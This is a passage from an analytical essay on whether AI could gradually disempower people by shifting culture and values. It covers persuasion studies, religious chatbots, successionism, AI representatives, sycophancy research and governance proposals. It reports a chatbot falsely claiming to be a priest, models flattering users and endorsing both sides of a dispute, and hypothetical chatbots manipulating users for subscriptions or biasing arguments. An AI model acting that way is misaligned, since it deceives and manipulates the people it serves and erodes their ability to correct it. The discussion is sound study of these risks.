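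Some changes in belief last longer. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker rated more than 99 per cent of a sample of the model's claims as true.

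The difference may be that a conspiracy theory rests on factual claims, and someone who learns that a piece of evidence was faked has no reason to forget it. An opinion about taxes or immigration depends more on values, and people keep hearing arguments about it from others. If this is right, AI could more easily have a lasting effect, good or bad, on what people believe about an institution, such as whether an election was honest, than on what they want from it. The method can spread mistakes as well as correct them, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

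Getting people to listen is harder outside an experiment. The researchers paid their participants, who spent a median of 14 minutes per conversation in the 2026 experiments on opinions. A commenter on the Econlib article made the same objection to Harari in 2023, writing that "Attention is scarce, not text" and asking how a political bot would ever get him to talk to it. Chatbots have since become part of many people's daily lives, so the objection is weaker when the persuader is an assistant someone already uses. It still applies to an unknown bot that messages strangers about a new religion.

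Rival persuaders can also cancel each other out. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate people chose in general elections. Voters already knew their party and heard from both sides. Chong and Druckman (2007) found that when people heard strong arguments from both sides of an issue, their opinions were usually close to those of people who had heard neither.

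If both sides of a debate use equally good AI, their effects might roughly cancel. If one side has AI and the other has elite debaters, the AI side would lead by about 5.6 points right after the conversations, based on the 2026 figures and assuming the two effects add up. No experiment has exposed the same person to both, so that assumption could easily be wrong.

For rivals' persuasion to cancel out, they must also all be able to get help from AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the models could decide which positions the models will argue for. A campaign to limit the power of AI companies might find that every good model argues its case badly. People would then hear plenty of argument on both sides of most questions, but much less from the campaign's side on this one. Command of language could then protect the power of one kind of institution, the AI company.

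### Religious authority and AI

Religious bodies have mostly treated AI as a tool for preparing or spreading human teaching, and have refused to give it religious office. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared in a priest's collar. Users soon got it to say that it was a real priest and to offer them absolution. Within days the group removed the collar and the title and presented it as a lay theologian called Justin. The chatbot had said the right words, but they had no effect because under Catholic rules only a priest can absolve sins.

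The Vatican has taken a similar position. Its 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, warns against treating AI as a substitute for God, which it calls idolatry. In an interview published later that year, Pope Leo XIV said he had refused to authorise an artificial version of himself that would have let people have an audience with it online. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution in June 2023 that accepted AI's usefulness and urged Christians to help shape it.

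Other religious bodies have gone further. In 2019 Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched an automated service that answered questions about prayer. In June 2023 more than 300 people attended a Protestant service in Fürth, Germany, that was mostly written by ChatGPT and led by avatars on a screen. Some worshippers liked it, while others complained that it had no heart. In both cases people with religious authority had arranged for the machine to speak, so its authority came from them and they could withdraw it.

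Evangelicals Now's *The lively oracles of God are the most valuable thing* (2023) responded to Harari's remarks about holy texts written by AI. Its title comes from the words spoken when a new British monarch is given a Bible at the coronation. Those words describe the Bible as valuable because believers think God speaks in it. A better-written book would not be valuable for that reason, so it would not compete with the Bible.

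*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (Jackson et al., 2023) provides some evidence that worshippers care who is speaking. Jackson and colleagues studied visitors to a Buddhist temple in Japan that uses a robot preacher, and randomly assigned visitors at a Taoist temple to hear a robot or a human. People found the robots less credible than human preachers, and those who heard a robot showed less commitment to the religion afterwards. The robots were much less capable than today's chatbots and couldn't hold a real conversation. But credibility depended partly on whether people thought the preacher had a mind, and more fluent language alone may not convince them that it does.

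Official refusals don't stop believers from asking a chatbot privately what their religion requires. Someone who finds its answers clearer and gentler than the priest's may stop asking the priest. Priests would then keep their offices but lose part of their role in guiding believers. It is unclear how common this is, because general surveys of chatbot use rarely cover religious questions. Most Americans in the Pew survey rejected AI advice about faith, but that may not predict what they ask in private.

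New religions don't face the same obstacle, because only the people who join have to recognise their texts, and no existing priests or courts can refuse. This is where Harari's argument is most plausible. He says in his Davos talk that almost all earlier religions claimed to come from a non-human intelligence, so an AI religion with millions of followers shouldn't sound far-fetched. But spiralism attracted few people, even though it had chatbots that could write scripture without limit.

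## When a change of values counts as a loss of control

Someone who finds a chatbot's religious advice clearer than the priest's may be glad to have switched. A whole society could likewise approve of values it picked up from AI systems. According to Premise 5, people would fail to notice or correct such a change, which assumes it needs correcting. Proponents therefore have to explain how people can lose control of their values while approving of the result.

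### Why people might approve of the change

Workers who lose their jobs notice the loss because they still want the income. Cultural change can alter what people want as well as what they get. Suppose people rate the privacy they want at 8 out of 10 and the privacy they have at 6. A generation later, both ratings are 3. People have half as much privacy as before, but they would report being more satisfied with it in a survey.

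Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem and concludes that public consultations, boycotts and elections are not enough to prevent it, since they work only if people object. Sahoo calls the whole process memetic capture, in which AI agents gradually displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest culture, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing or responds to human preferences, and people can no longer recognise what has happened.

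This definition has a problem because people may prefer things that don't help them flourish. A culture that changed people's preferences and then satisfied them would respond to those preferences very well, so it could count as capture only if it failed to serve their flourishing. To judge that, someone would have to define flourishing without relying on what people now want. The definition also leaves out communities that knowingly give up cultural influence. Sahoo would respect that choice if they made it democratically, while keeping the means to reverse it, and admits that this is a tension "without clean resolution".

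Another problem is that no evidence could count against the claim if complaints are taken as a sign that people are losing influence and contentment as a sign that they have already lost it. The claim is more plausible if the loss is a matter of degree. Values rarely all change at once, so people can use one to criticise another, and older people remember how things were. People may notice some distortions and miss others, as users did in Anthropic's study of conversations with Claude.

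### Values that nobody chose

Every generation gets most of its values from forces it didn't choose. In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster found that after cable television arrived in Indian villages, women there became less likely to say that a husband could be justified in beating his wife, and less likely to want their next child to be a boy. Few people would call this a loss of control, even though the broadcasters wanted viewers and nobody had voted for the change.

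The AI case therefore can't be worse just because people didn't choose where their new values came from, though other differences might make it worse. The people who wrote Indian soap operas had much the same needs as their viewers, and they competed with relatives, priests and teachers for influence. A few AI models could influence most people at once, before anyone could see the results. These differences make a bad outcome more likely, but they don't show that any particular change is bad.

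One response would be to build AI assistants that hold people to the values they already have. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, warn against this. In their model, a user's values V move toward the values E that suit current conditions, and also toward M, the assistant's picture of the user, which is always slightly out of date. Without social influence and random changes, the equations are:

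- User: V changes by w(E − V) + α(M − V) at each step
- Assistant: M changes by λ(V − M) at each step

If conditions move by a steady amount v at each step, V and M eventually move at the same speed but stay behind conditions. The assistant trails the user by v/λ, and the user trails conditions by (v/w) × (1 + α/λ). With made-up values of 0.2 for the assistant's influence α and 0.05 for its learning rate λ, the user is five times as far behind as someone without an assistant. The user may still trust the assistant, because trust in this model depends on how well the assistant matches the user, even if both are far behind conditions.

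The model assumes that some set of values suits current conditions best. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting social pressure is sometimes a moral necessity. Still, keeping everyone's values fixed would have prevented the change in Indian women's views on domestic violence, so proponents need a way to tell good changes from bad ones.

### Endorsement after reflection

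Perhaps a change is legitimate if people endorse their new values after thinking carefully about them. But it is hard to decide whose reflection counts. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank, and he expected readers to refuse it. Someone who has spent ten happy years connected may think just as carefully and decide to stay. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already connected and could return to real life. When he told them nothing about that life, about half chose to stay. People's answers therefore seem to depend partly on which life they start from.

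Tomašev and colleagues discuss two philosophers who have worked on this. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people so much that they can't judge those experiences in advance. Richard Pettigrew proposes giving some weight to the values of a person's past, present and expected future selves. The result can depend heavily on the weights. One of Kulveit's worrying cases is uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer. If each of a thousand copies counted as a future self, their approval would easily outweigh the original person's refusal.

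The same influence that changed people's values may also guide their reflection. Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. He was writing about coercion, so his principle applies only loosely to persuasion. But if people reflected on the experience machine with help from an assistant whose maker sold the machines, their approval would be weak evidence.

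### Learning where a value came from

John Christman's account of autonomy puts more weight on how people acquired their desires and values. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he argued that a desire is a person's own if they did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it, as long as nothing impaired their ability to reflect. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked whether the person would feel alienated from a value after reflecting on how they came to have it.

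This test works well in many cases, and it doesn't require anyone else to decide what is good for the person whose values changed. An Indian woman who learned that soap operas had changed her mind about domestic violence would probably be glad. A man who had willed his savings to a chatbot might be unhappy to learn that it had talked about its suffering because such talk kept users subscribing.

But people can only apply the test if they can find out how they came to hold a value. It might come from slight biases in thousands of conversations, some of them with friends who had talked to the same chatbot. If the value passed from one model to another through subliminal learning, even the developers might not know. The new values could also include approval of the process that produced them. Someone who believes AI systems are morally wiser than people would be reassured to hear that an AI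 system had taught them this belief.

### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to illustrate adaptive preferences, which form when people stop wanting something because they can't have it, without noticing that this is the reason. Elster distinguishes this from learning and from deliberately training oneself to want less. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the old desire returns when the option becomes available again.

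Real cases can be hard to classify. Ireland banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in 2004. According to Fong and colleagues (2006), Irish smokers' support for a total ban in pubs rose from 13 per cent before the law to 46 per cent afterwards. They may have learned that they liked smoke-free pubs, or they may have come to accept a rule they couldn't change. If people came to approve of the limits on autonomy that Kulveit worries about, their approval would be ambiguous in the same way.

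Martha Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction can't settle such questions. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes poor women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't think of themselves as malnourished until they received information from a government programme, and who then began demanding clean water and other services. Nussbaum proposes a list of capabilities that everyone should have, including health, practical reason and control over one's environment. A life in the experience machine would fall short of this list however happy it was, and so would a life under very strict limits. But someone has to defend the list to people who reject it. A society that had come to value AI guardianship might say that its members no longer needed control over their environment.

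### The ability to change back

People disagree about what belongs on such a list, but they can often agree on whether a society could still reverse a change. To do so, the society would need information about the alternatives, the legal and practical power to return to them, and at least some people who might want to. The last condition matters because an exit from the experience machine gives people little control if no one inside ever wants to use it.

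This test is too strict for individuals, who make irreversible choices all the time, for example by having children. It fits whole societies better, because one person's irreversible choice leaves everyone else free to choose differently. The test also doesn't show whether a society's values are good. Footbinding lasted for centuries in China, even though families could have given it up together at any time.

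The tests give different answers for Kulveit's cases. The entries below are rough judgements, with cable television for comparison.

| Change | Would people endorse it on reflection? | Would they still endorse it on learning its origin? | Is it an adaptive preference? | Could they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable television reduces acceptance of domestic violence | Probably | Probably | No | Yes |
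| People give resources to AI successors | Depends on who advises them | Doubtful if the adviser gained from it | Possibly, if they think AI control is inevitable | Mostly no |
| People upload themselves | The original and the copy may disagree | Depends on whether the sellers were honest | Possibly, if they think biological humans have no future | No, once the body has died |
| People enter experience machines | Users may, others may not | Depends on whether the sellers were honest | No, since the machine adds an option | Only if users can still want to leave |
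| People accept limits meant to prevent harm | Often more so over time | Depends on whether the stated reasons were true | Hard to tell | Yes, while voters can repeal them |

The best test of whether people have lost control is whether they can reverse the change. The other tests better show whether the new values are really theirs or good for them. Premise 5 requires both kinds of failure, since a reversible change that people would endorse under good conditions isn't a problem.

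### AI successionism

The first case on Kulveit's list is AI successionism, the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he explains why this view might spread whether or not it is true. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous but want to see themselves as good. Others dread becoming obsolete. Believing that AI is a worthy successor to humanity relieves both kinds of discomfort. In Elster's terms, people who expect to lose control of the future may convince themselves that they didn't need it.

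Successionism is older than language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children" in a 1988 book, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has also compared AI systems to children who will become their own beings. The spread of successionism among technologists is therefore poor evidence that AI systems are changing people's values. Kulveit thinks AI systems could start to change them, because chatbot personas that claim to be conscious can lead users to protect them. But companies have reasons to train their assistants to deny being conscious, and he says the overall effect is unclear.

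Explaining why a belief is comforting doesn't show that it's false. Rejecting successionism is comforting too, for anyone who is afraid of being replaced. Kulveit therefore also argues against the view directly:

- **Waiting.** People could become much wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand anything over.
- **Irreversibility.** Replacing humanity might permanently destroy things whose value nobody yet understands.
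- **Legitimacy.** Most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery.

The arguments from waiting and irreversibility would still apply if successionism became popular, because they concern when and how people should decide. The argument from legitimacy would weaken as more people accepted successionism. If most people came to want AI successors, Kulveit would have to show that something was wrong with how they had been persuaded.

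He also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Expecting to change one's mind is a reason to change it now only if one expects to be convinced by good reasons. This answers a tempting argument for successionism, that people who expect AI to convince them within fifty years should save time and agree now.

### Changes that might be moral progress

Some changes that look like drift could be improvements. Many people once saw the abolition of slavery or equal rights for women as a corruption of sound values. If each change had needed the approval of the previous generation, much moral progress would have been impossible. AI systems may have experiences that matter morally, and Kulveit himself calls flat denials of this unsound. If they do, a culture that gave them some protection and resources might be right, even if AI systems had helped persuade people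 to do so.

A chatbot's statements about its feelings are much weaker evidence than formerly enslaved people's accounts of what had happened to them, because a company can train a chatbot either to claim feelings or to deny them. Giving AI systems moral consideration doesn't require replacing people, just as ending slavery didn't require the former owners to disappear. People could therefore extend concern to AI systems while keeping the power to change their own minds later.

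### If elections, police and property survive

The participant from Belgium in the discussion of *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* doubts that any of this counts as disempowerment. He expects the Belgian police to stop any person or robot that tries to kill him. If his labour becomes worthless, he will still have dividends from his savings and probably some welfare payments. A government that stopped protecting people or property, he argues, would lose the next election. Unless a coup removes these protections, the danger he still sees is that free people may use their property badly.

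The thought experiment about Amy, Bob and Charles supports treating this as a matter of degree. Suppose Amy's captured future is worth 0, Bob's ordinary human future is worth 1, and Charles's more efficient future is worth 100. A world in which 99 per cent of people ended up like Amy and 1 per cent like Charles would then be worth as much as one in which everyone ended up like Bob. The commenter who proposed the thought experiment adds Dorothy, who governs her stars wisely enough to do far better than Charles. On this view, helping people make wiser choices matters more than protecting them from AI-made ideas in particular.

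This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every bad choice is a loss of control. People have always joined foolish movements and wasted money, and stopping them by force would take away more control than it protected. But the calculation leaves out whether the 99 per cent lost something they were entitled to keep.

The objection is weaker if most people's values change for the same reason, because elections correct mistakes best when voters make different ones. Suppose 10,001 voters each have a 51 per cent chance of choosing the option they would endorse on reflection. If they decide independently, the majority will choose it about 98 per cent of the time. If they all follow one AI adviser that is right 51 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 51 per cent of the time. Real voters have never been fully independent, and people may use several different advisers, so the true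 difference would be smaller.

Working elections can also produce decisions that later elections can't undo. Another participant imagines people repeatedly voting to let AI systems do more with less supervision, and each time getting richer with nothing bad happening. The Belgian participant accepts that people might vote for successionist parties while every democratic institution still works. If such a party lawfully gave AI systems powers that no later parliament could take back, future voters would be unable to correct the mistake.

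## Whether AI that serves its users would prevent the drift

A voter tempted by such a party could ask an AI assistant what the law would do and whether anyone could later repeal it. If the assistant answered honestly and enough voters listened, the party might lose. Some critics of the gradual disempowerment thesis argue that premise 5 fails because assistants that really served their users would likewise notice the cultural drift and warn them.

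### An AI representative for every person

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes this case most directly in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025). The intelligence curse is the idea that powerful people and institutions stop looking after everyone else once they no longer need other people's labour. Greenblatt proposes giving each person an AI representative that is competitive with other AI systems and aligned with that person. It would advise them and could act for them, for example by investing their savings. It would warn shareholders if they were losing control of a company, and voters if they were losing control of a democracy. It would also point out preferences that its user might change on reflection, unless asked not to.

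Greenblatt thinks AI representatives that serve their users would solve most of the problem if people got them before losing power. He would require AI companies to give outside firms enough access to retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer the assistant most loyal to its user.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he calls very rough, Tom Davidson gives another reason to expect culture to correct itself. He argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, and that others will copy those who flourish. Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if researchers solved alignment, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

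*Design Sketches* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, describes what such assistants could look like. One would choose what a user reads and ask a few days later whether it was worthwhile. Another would interrupt someone about to send an angry email. Forethought thinks developers could build basic versions now, but doubts that today's models are reliable enough for the full designs.

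Proponents of the thesis accept part of this argument. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, agrees that AI systems aligned to one person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem themselves. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, says that AI systems representing individuals would help slightly but would not be enough.

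### When each choice is good and the result is bad

Suppose 600 people in a town follow the same television drama. Each viewer gets 4 points of enjoyment from the drama itself and 1 more for every 100 people who watch, because they can talk about it. When everyone watches, each person gets 10 points. An AI system then offers each person a personalised story that nobody else sees. Some people like theirs more than others do, so the table divides the town into six groups of 100.

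| Group deciding | Value of the drama at that point | Value of the personalised story | Viewers left after the group switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.5 | 500 |
| B | 9 | 9.5 | 400 |
| C | 8 | 8.5 | 300 |
| D | 7 | 7.5 | 200 |
| E | 6 | 6.5 | 100 |
| F | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |

Everyone chose the better option, and an assistant that recommended switching gave its user correct advice. Yet average enjoyment fell from 10 to 8, and only group A ended up better off. By leaving, its members gained a total of 50 points but caused the other 500 people to lose a total of 500.

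A warning wouldn't prevent this. Each viewer adds only a hundredth of a point to every other viewer's enjoyment, so someone in group B who knows exactly what will happen still does better by switching once group A has gone. A simple promise to keep watching would also fail, because group A prefers to leave even if everyone else stays.

But a deal that included compensation could work. If each of the other 500 people gave up slightly more than 0.1 points to compensate group A for staying, all six groups would do better than with personalised stories. Assistants could negotiate such deals much more easily than people can, which supports Greenblatt's argument. They would still need a way to handle people who enjoyed the drama but refused to contribute.

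The numbers are made up, and people could share their personalised stories with friends. The points also leave out that a shared story gives people characters and situations they all know, which they can use to argue about how to behave.

Social media provides evidence that such traps exist. Bursztyn and colleagues asked American university students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for a few weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, 2023). On average, they wanted $59 if other students kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to stop. An assistant that considered only one student's interests at a time would have advised each of them to keep using TikTok.

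### Competition to please users

Firms that could retrain any model might compete to flatter users instead of serving them well. Davidson himself describes this in his best case for the thesis. In his scenario, about 20 companies make the leading models and hundreds of others adapt them. Sellers offer flattering, subtly addictive assistants, and most people choose ones that play down long-term risks. Truthful assistants remain available, but demand for them shrinks, and everyone else treats their warnings as an attack. He found this more convincing than he had expected.

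Cheng and colleagues studied part of this question in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Participants still rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

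Flattery can also weaken a norm that two people share. *ELEPHANT* (2025), another study led by Cheng, presented models with each side of the same moral conflict. In 48 per cent of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they had done nothing wrong. If two flatmates each consult an assistant like this about a dispute, both come away satisfied and the dispute gets harder to settle.

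Davidson expects people to copy those who flourish, which is most plausible when harm shows quickly, as fish poisoning did on Yasawa. But someone whose assistant has agreed with them for ten years may still look confident and successful. Forethought accepts that the people who would gain most from help with reflection may be the least likely to use it, and that platforms funded by advertising may resist. Forethought suggests starting with people who are already unhappy with social media and firms for which mistakes are expensive. This could create a market for good assistants, but it would protect the wider culture only if many other people followed.

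AI representatives may also differ greatly in power. One commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined being represented by GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of the more capable o4, and expected the government's systems to persuade GPT-4 to agree with them. Kulveit makes a related point with a hypothetical example in which people have 60 per cent of the agency in the world, and companies and states have 20 per cent each. If AI made people twice as capable and companies and states ten times as capable, people's share would fall to about 23 per cent, even though everyone had become more capable.

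Another commenter thought the representatives would come too late, because companies and governments will use AI better than ordinary people do until it makes human skill irrelevant, and after that people will have nothing left to bargain with. A third replied that the powerful aren't a single group and that rivals would check one another. That is a reasonable answer for politics, where parties want opposite things, but it works less well for culture, because companies that otherwise compete may all profit from holding people's attention.

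### Serving preferences that are moving

An assistant can faithfully serve its user's current preferences while the user's values drift a long way. Suppose it scores those values out of 100 each month and gives a warning if any score has moved by more than 2 points since the previous month. A score that moves 1.5 points a month in the same direction never sets off the warning, but after five years it has moved 90 points.

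Comparing the user with a fixed starting point would catch this change in the second month. But it would also trigger a warning whenever someone became less prejudiced or took up a religion, and the user might soon switch the warnings off. Asking people later what they think of their choices doesn't solve the problem either. In Forethought's design, users rate an article days after reading it, which helps detect choices made on impulse. But if a year of reading has changed what they find worthwhile, they will rate the article by their new standard.

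Greenblatt's representative is meant to serve people's present preferences and also tell them what they might think after further reflection. But its maker could influence that reflection, as a seller of experience machines might. A more modest design would keep a dated record of what the user valued and why, and show it to them from time to time. The assistant wouldn't have to judge whether a change in the user's values was good. At 30, a user could reread their teenage reasons for wanting privacy and might find them persuasive or silly. This would help individuals more than societies, because a child who grew up after a society's values had changed would have no earlier record of their own.

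### What developers tell their models to do

The largest developers have adopted some of the critics' aims. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI instructed the models not to flatter users or steer them in pursuit of the models' own agenda. In October 2025 it added a section on supporting users' relationships with other people and not encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

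The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 goes further on independent thinking. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage people to reason for themselves. Some reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so someone who wants a piece of code need not learn to write it. Anthropic also notes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all the same way could affect society as a whole. It has therefore asked Claude to consider how its conversations together shape norms, though Claude sees only one conversation at a time and can't observe that effect.

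Tests suggest that models have followed such principles unevenly. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon et al., 2025) measured six kinds of support for users' agency, including whether assistants encourage learning and leave important decisions to the user. Support was generally low to moderate, and more capable models were not consistently better. Anthropic's models gave the most support overall but did worse than the others at avoiding manipulating users' values.

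That last result is hard to interpret, because helping someone reflect and pushing them toward other values can look alike. If a user says that loyalty to family matters more than honesty, readers may disagree about whether a question about that belief is useful or interferes. The tests also used models released before Anthropic's constitution, so they don't measure how well the company's newer models comply with it. Even if those models complied perfectly, their behavior would depend on a document that the company can rewrite.

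### Assemblies, subsidies and control over culture

Sahoo proposes that citizens set the rules together in permanent assemblies. Members would be chosen by lottery, with guaranteed places for groups such as Indigenous communities and linguistic minorities. Regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions unless a court found that a decision violated fundamental rights. Because an assembly would work in 18-month cycles, developers would have to show that any new class of cultural AI was safe for culture and get approval before releasing it. An international body would coordinate the rules and could recommend a pause on risky applications.

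Letting people judge a product before its release is a sensible answer to changing preferences, because the product hasn't influenced them yet. But this doesn't work for long, because after several cycles the people drawn by lottery would have grown up with products that earlier assemblies had approved. Sahoo would also give communities places in proportion to their "cultural stake" instead of their electoral weight, and whoever measured that stake would have a lot of power.

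Similar bodies have been tried. An Irish citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a chair discussed abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended changing the law. Parliament then called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The assembly informed voters but could not overrule them, which seems safer than binding authority, though slower. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help write a set of principles, then trained a model on them. This showed that a developer can train a model on public input, but Anthropic ran the exercise and was not bound by it.

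Approval before release is the riskiest part of Sahoo's plan. England required licences for printing for much of the seventeenth century, and governments used them to suppress critics. A regulator that decides whether an AI storyteller is safe for culture would have similar power, and large companies could afford the application more easily than small ones. China's requirement that AI services uphold "core socialist values" shows that a government can justify controlling culture by claiming to protect it. Kulveit's best guess is that people need something like a state designed to empower its citizens, which raises the problem of ensuring that the state continues to empower them.

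Subsidies are gentler because they don't ban anything. In the town with the television drama, a public grant worth slightly more than 50 points would keep group A watching. But a public body would have to choose which drama to support. Public broadcasters have often chosen well when the law protected them from political interference, while Poland's became a mouthpiece for the governing party after 2015.

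Greenblatt's plan to open up companies' models avoids putting anyone in charge of content. He adds that companies would have to sell access without terms that gave them substantial control over its use. This would protect people from a single firm's values, but the town would still lose its drama, because 600 good choices caused that loss, not a bad assistant. Preventing it takes a collective decision about culture, and how easily people can correct a mistaken decision matters. Viewers can see a subsidised drama and ask the next government to stop funding it, but they have much less chance to object when a regulator refuses a licence, because they never see the work that was refused.

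## What would make the change irreversible

Premise 6 is that cultural change could reach a point where people have no realistic way of ever restoring what they lost. By contrast, voters who dislike a subsidised drama can get the subsidy stopped within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss in premise 6 "effectively irreversible", which could mean three quite different things.

### Impossible, too costly or no longer wanted

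Some changes cannot be reversed because something needed to reverse them has been lost. The people of Easter Island carved signs called rongorongo on wooden tablets. Slave raids and epidemics in the 1860s killed most of the people who could read them. About two dozen inscribed objects survive, but nobody has deciphered the signs.

Other changes can be reversed, but the losses would be too great. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses railways to show how early choices become hard to undo. Before the Civil War, American companies laid track in more than twenty incompatible widths, and a company that changed its own track would have cut itself off from some of its neighbours. In 1886, railway companies across the South agreed on a date and moved the rails on about 11,500 miles of track within two days. Like the families who gave up footbinding together, the companies found that most of the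 losses came from changing alone.

People may also stop wanting to reverse a change, even if they easily could. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) cites early European accounts of Aboriginal Tasmanians who watched the visitors catch huge amounts of fish and were disgusted at the thought of eating it. If their ancestors had eaten fish, as many archaeologists think, only taste kept these Tasmanians from eating it again.

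Premise 6 requires either the first situation or a burden that no amount of cooperation could reduce. If people merely stop wanting their old values, a later generation can change its mind. But an unwanted tradition eventually becomes hard or impossible to revive, because people stop teaching it and the last experts die.

### Skills with too few learners

Henrich built a model of how this happens. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Part of the difference arose because Tasmanians had lost tools they once made. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared soon afterwards.

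In the model, each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, typically by an amount α. But their results vary, with a spread of β, so a few may do better by luck or experiment. The next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is:

Change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the skill people lose through imperfect copying. The second is the skill they gain from having many attempts to choose from, which grows with the number of learners, N. Skill declines if N is below exp(α/β − 0.577), which is about 616 when α is seven times β and about 4,550 when it is nine times β. *Chapter 13 Demography*, from a textbook on simulating cultural evolution, finds similar thresholds of about 639 and 4,806.

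Henrich estimated that Tasmania had 800 to 1,000 people learning any given skill. By his formula, that many learners can sustain a skill with a ratio of 7 but not one with a ratio of 9. This would explain why Tasmanians kept and even improved their stone tools while losing harder crafts. If people copy their parents most of the time and the best practitioner only occasionally, skills decline more slowly, but the population threshold is the same.

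Archaeologists dispute nearly every part of the Tasmanian case. The fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals, which would mean Tasmanians never fished, though Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the later layers after fish bones disappear. Others argue that people dropped these tools because they were no longer worth making in that climate. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, where it is colder, had fishing nets, bows and sewn clothing. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, part of a long exchange with him, objects that models like his contradict what is known about hunter-gatherers.

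Evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that among 40 farming and herding groups, larger populations had more varied and complex tools. But *Expanding the causal menu* quotes a later review in which more than two-thirds of the tests did not support the population-size hypothesis. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicted complex tools better than population density did. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, showed that population matters much less in models of cumulative culture when complexity is defined differently.

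Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that the number of people who share information matters, and that a census doesn't measure this. They also cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups kept more skills, and said that the theory depends little on the Tasmanian case. This defence is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test on past societies, because nobody recorded who learned from whom.

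The model still shows how AI could cause a skill to be lost without anyone banning it. If only a tenth as many people learn to write novels or interpret religious law, the best of them will probably be less good, and their students will start from a lower level. An AI tutor could prevent this by making copying more accurate. If it cuts α from 7 to 5 while β stays at 1, the threshold falls from 616 learners to 83. But if every learner has the same tutor, they may become more alike. If β falls to 0.5 with α still at 5, the threshold rises to about 12,400, because hardly anyone then does better than their teacher.

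Moral traditions fit the model less well than crafts do. Learners can see who makes the best net, but they may disagree about whose way of life to copy.

### Hebrew, Tasmanian languages and archives

Records can make up for a shortage of practitioners. Hebrew had not been any community's everyday language for well over a thousand years when Eliezer Ben-Yehuda settled in Jerusalem in 1881 and decided to raise his children to speak it. By 1922 so many people spoke it that the British made it an official language of Palestine, and about nine million people speak it today.

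Hebrew had advantages that most lost traditions lack. Jews had gone on praying, studying and writing in it, so it never ran short of readers. Immigrants from many countries also needed a common language. Even so, the spoken Hebrew that emerged was new, with sounds and sentence patterns influenced by Yiddish and the other languages they already spoke.

Lost languages are harder to revive when the records are poorer, as in Tasmania. Colonists killed or displaced most of the island's Aboriginal people in the nineteenth century, and its original languages fell out of use. In the 1990s, descendants of the Aboriginal people began building a language called palawa kani from surviving word lists and recordings. They combined several of the original languages because too little material survived to revive any one of them separately.

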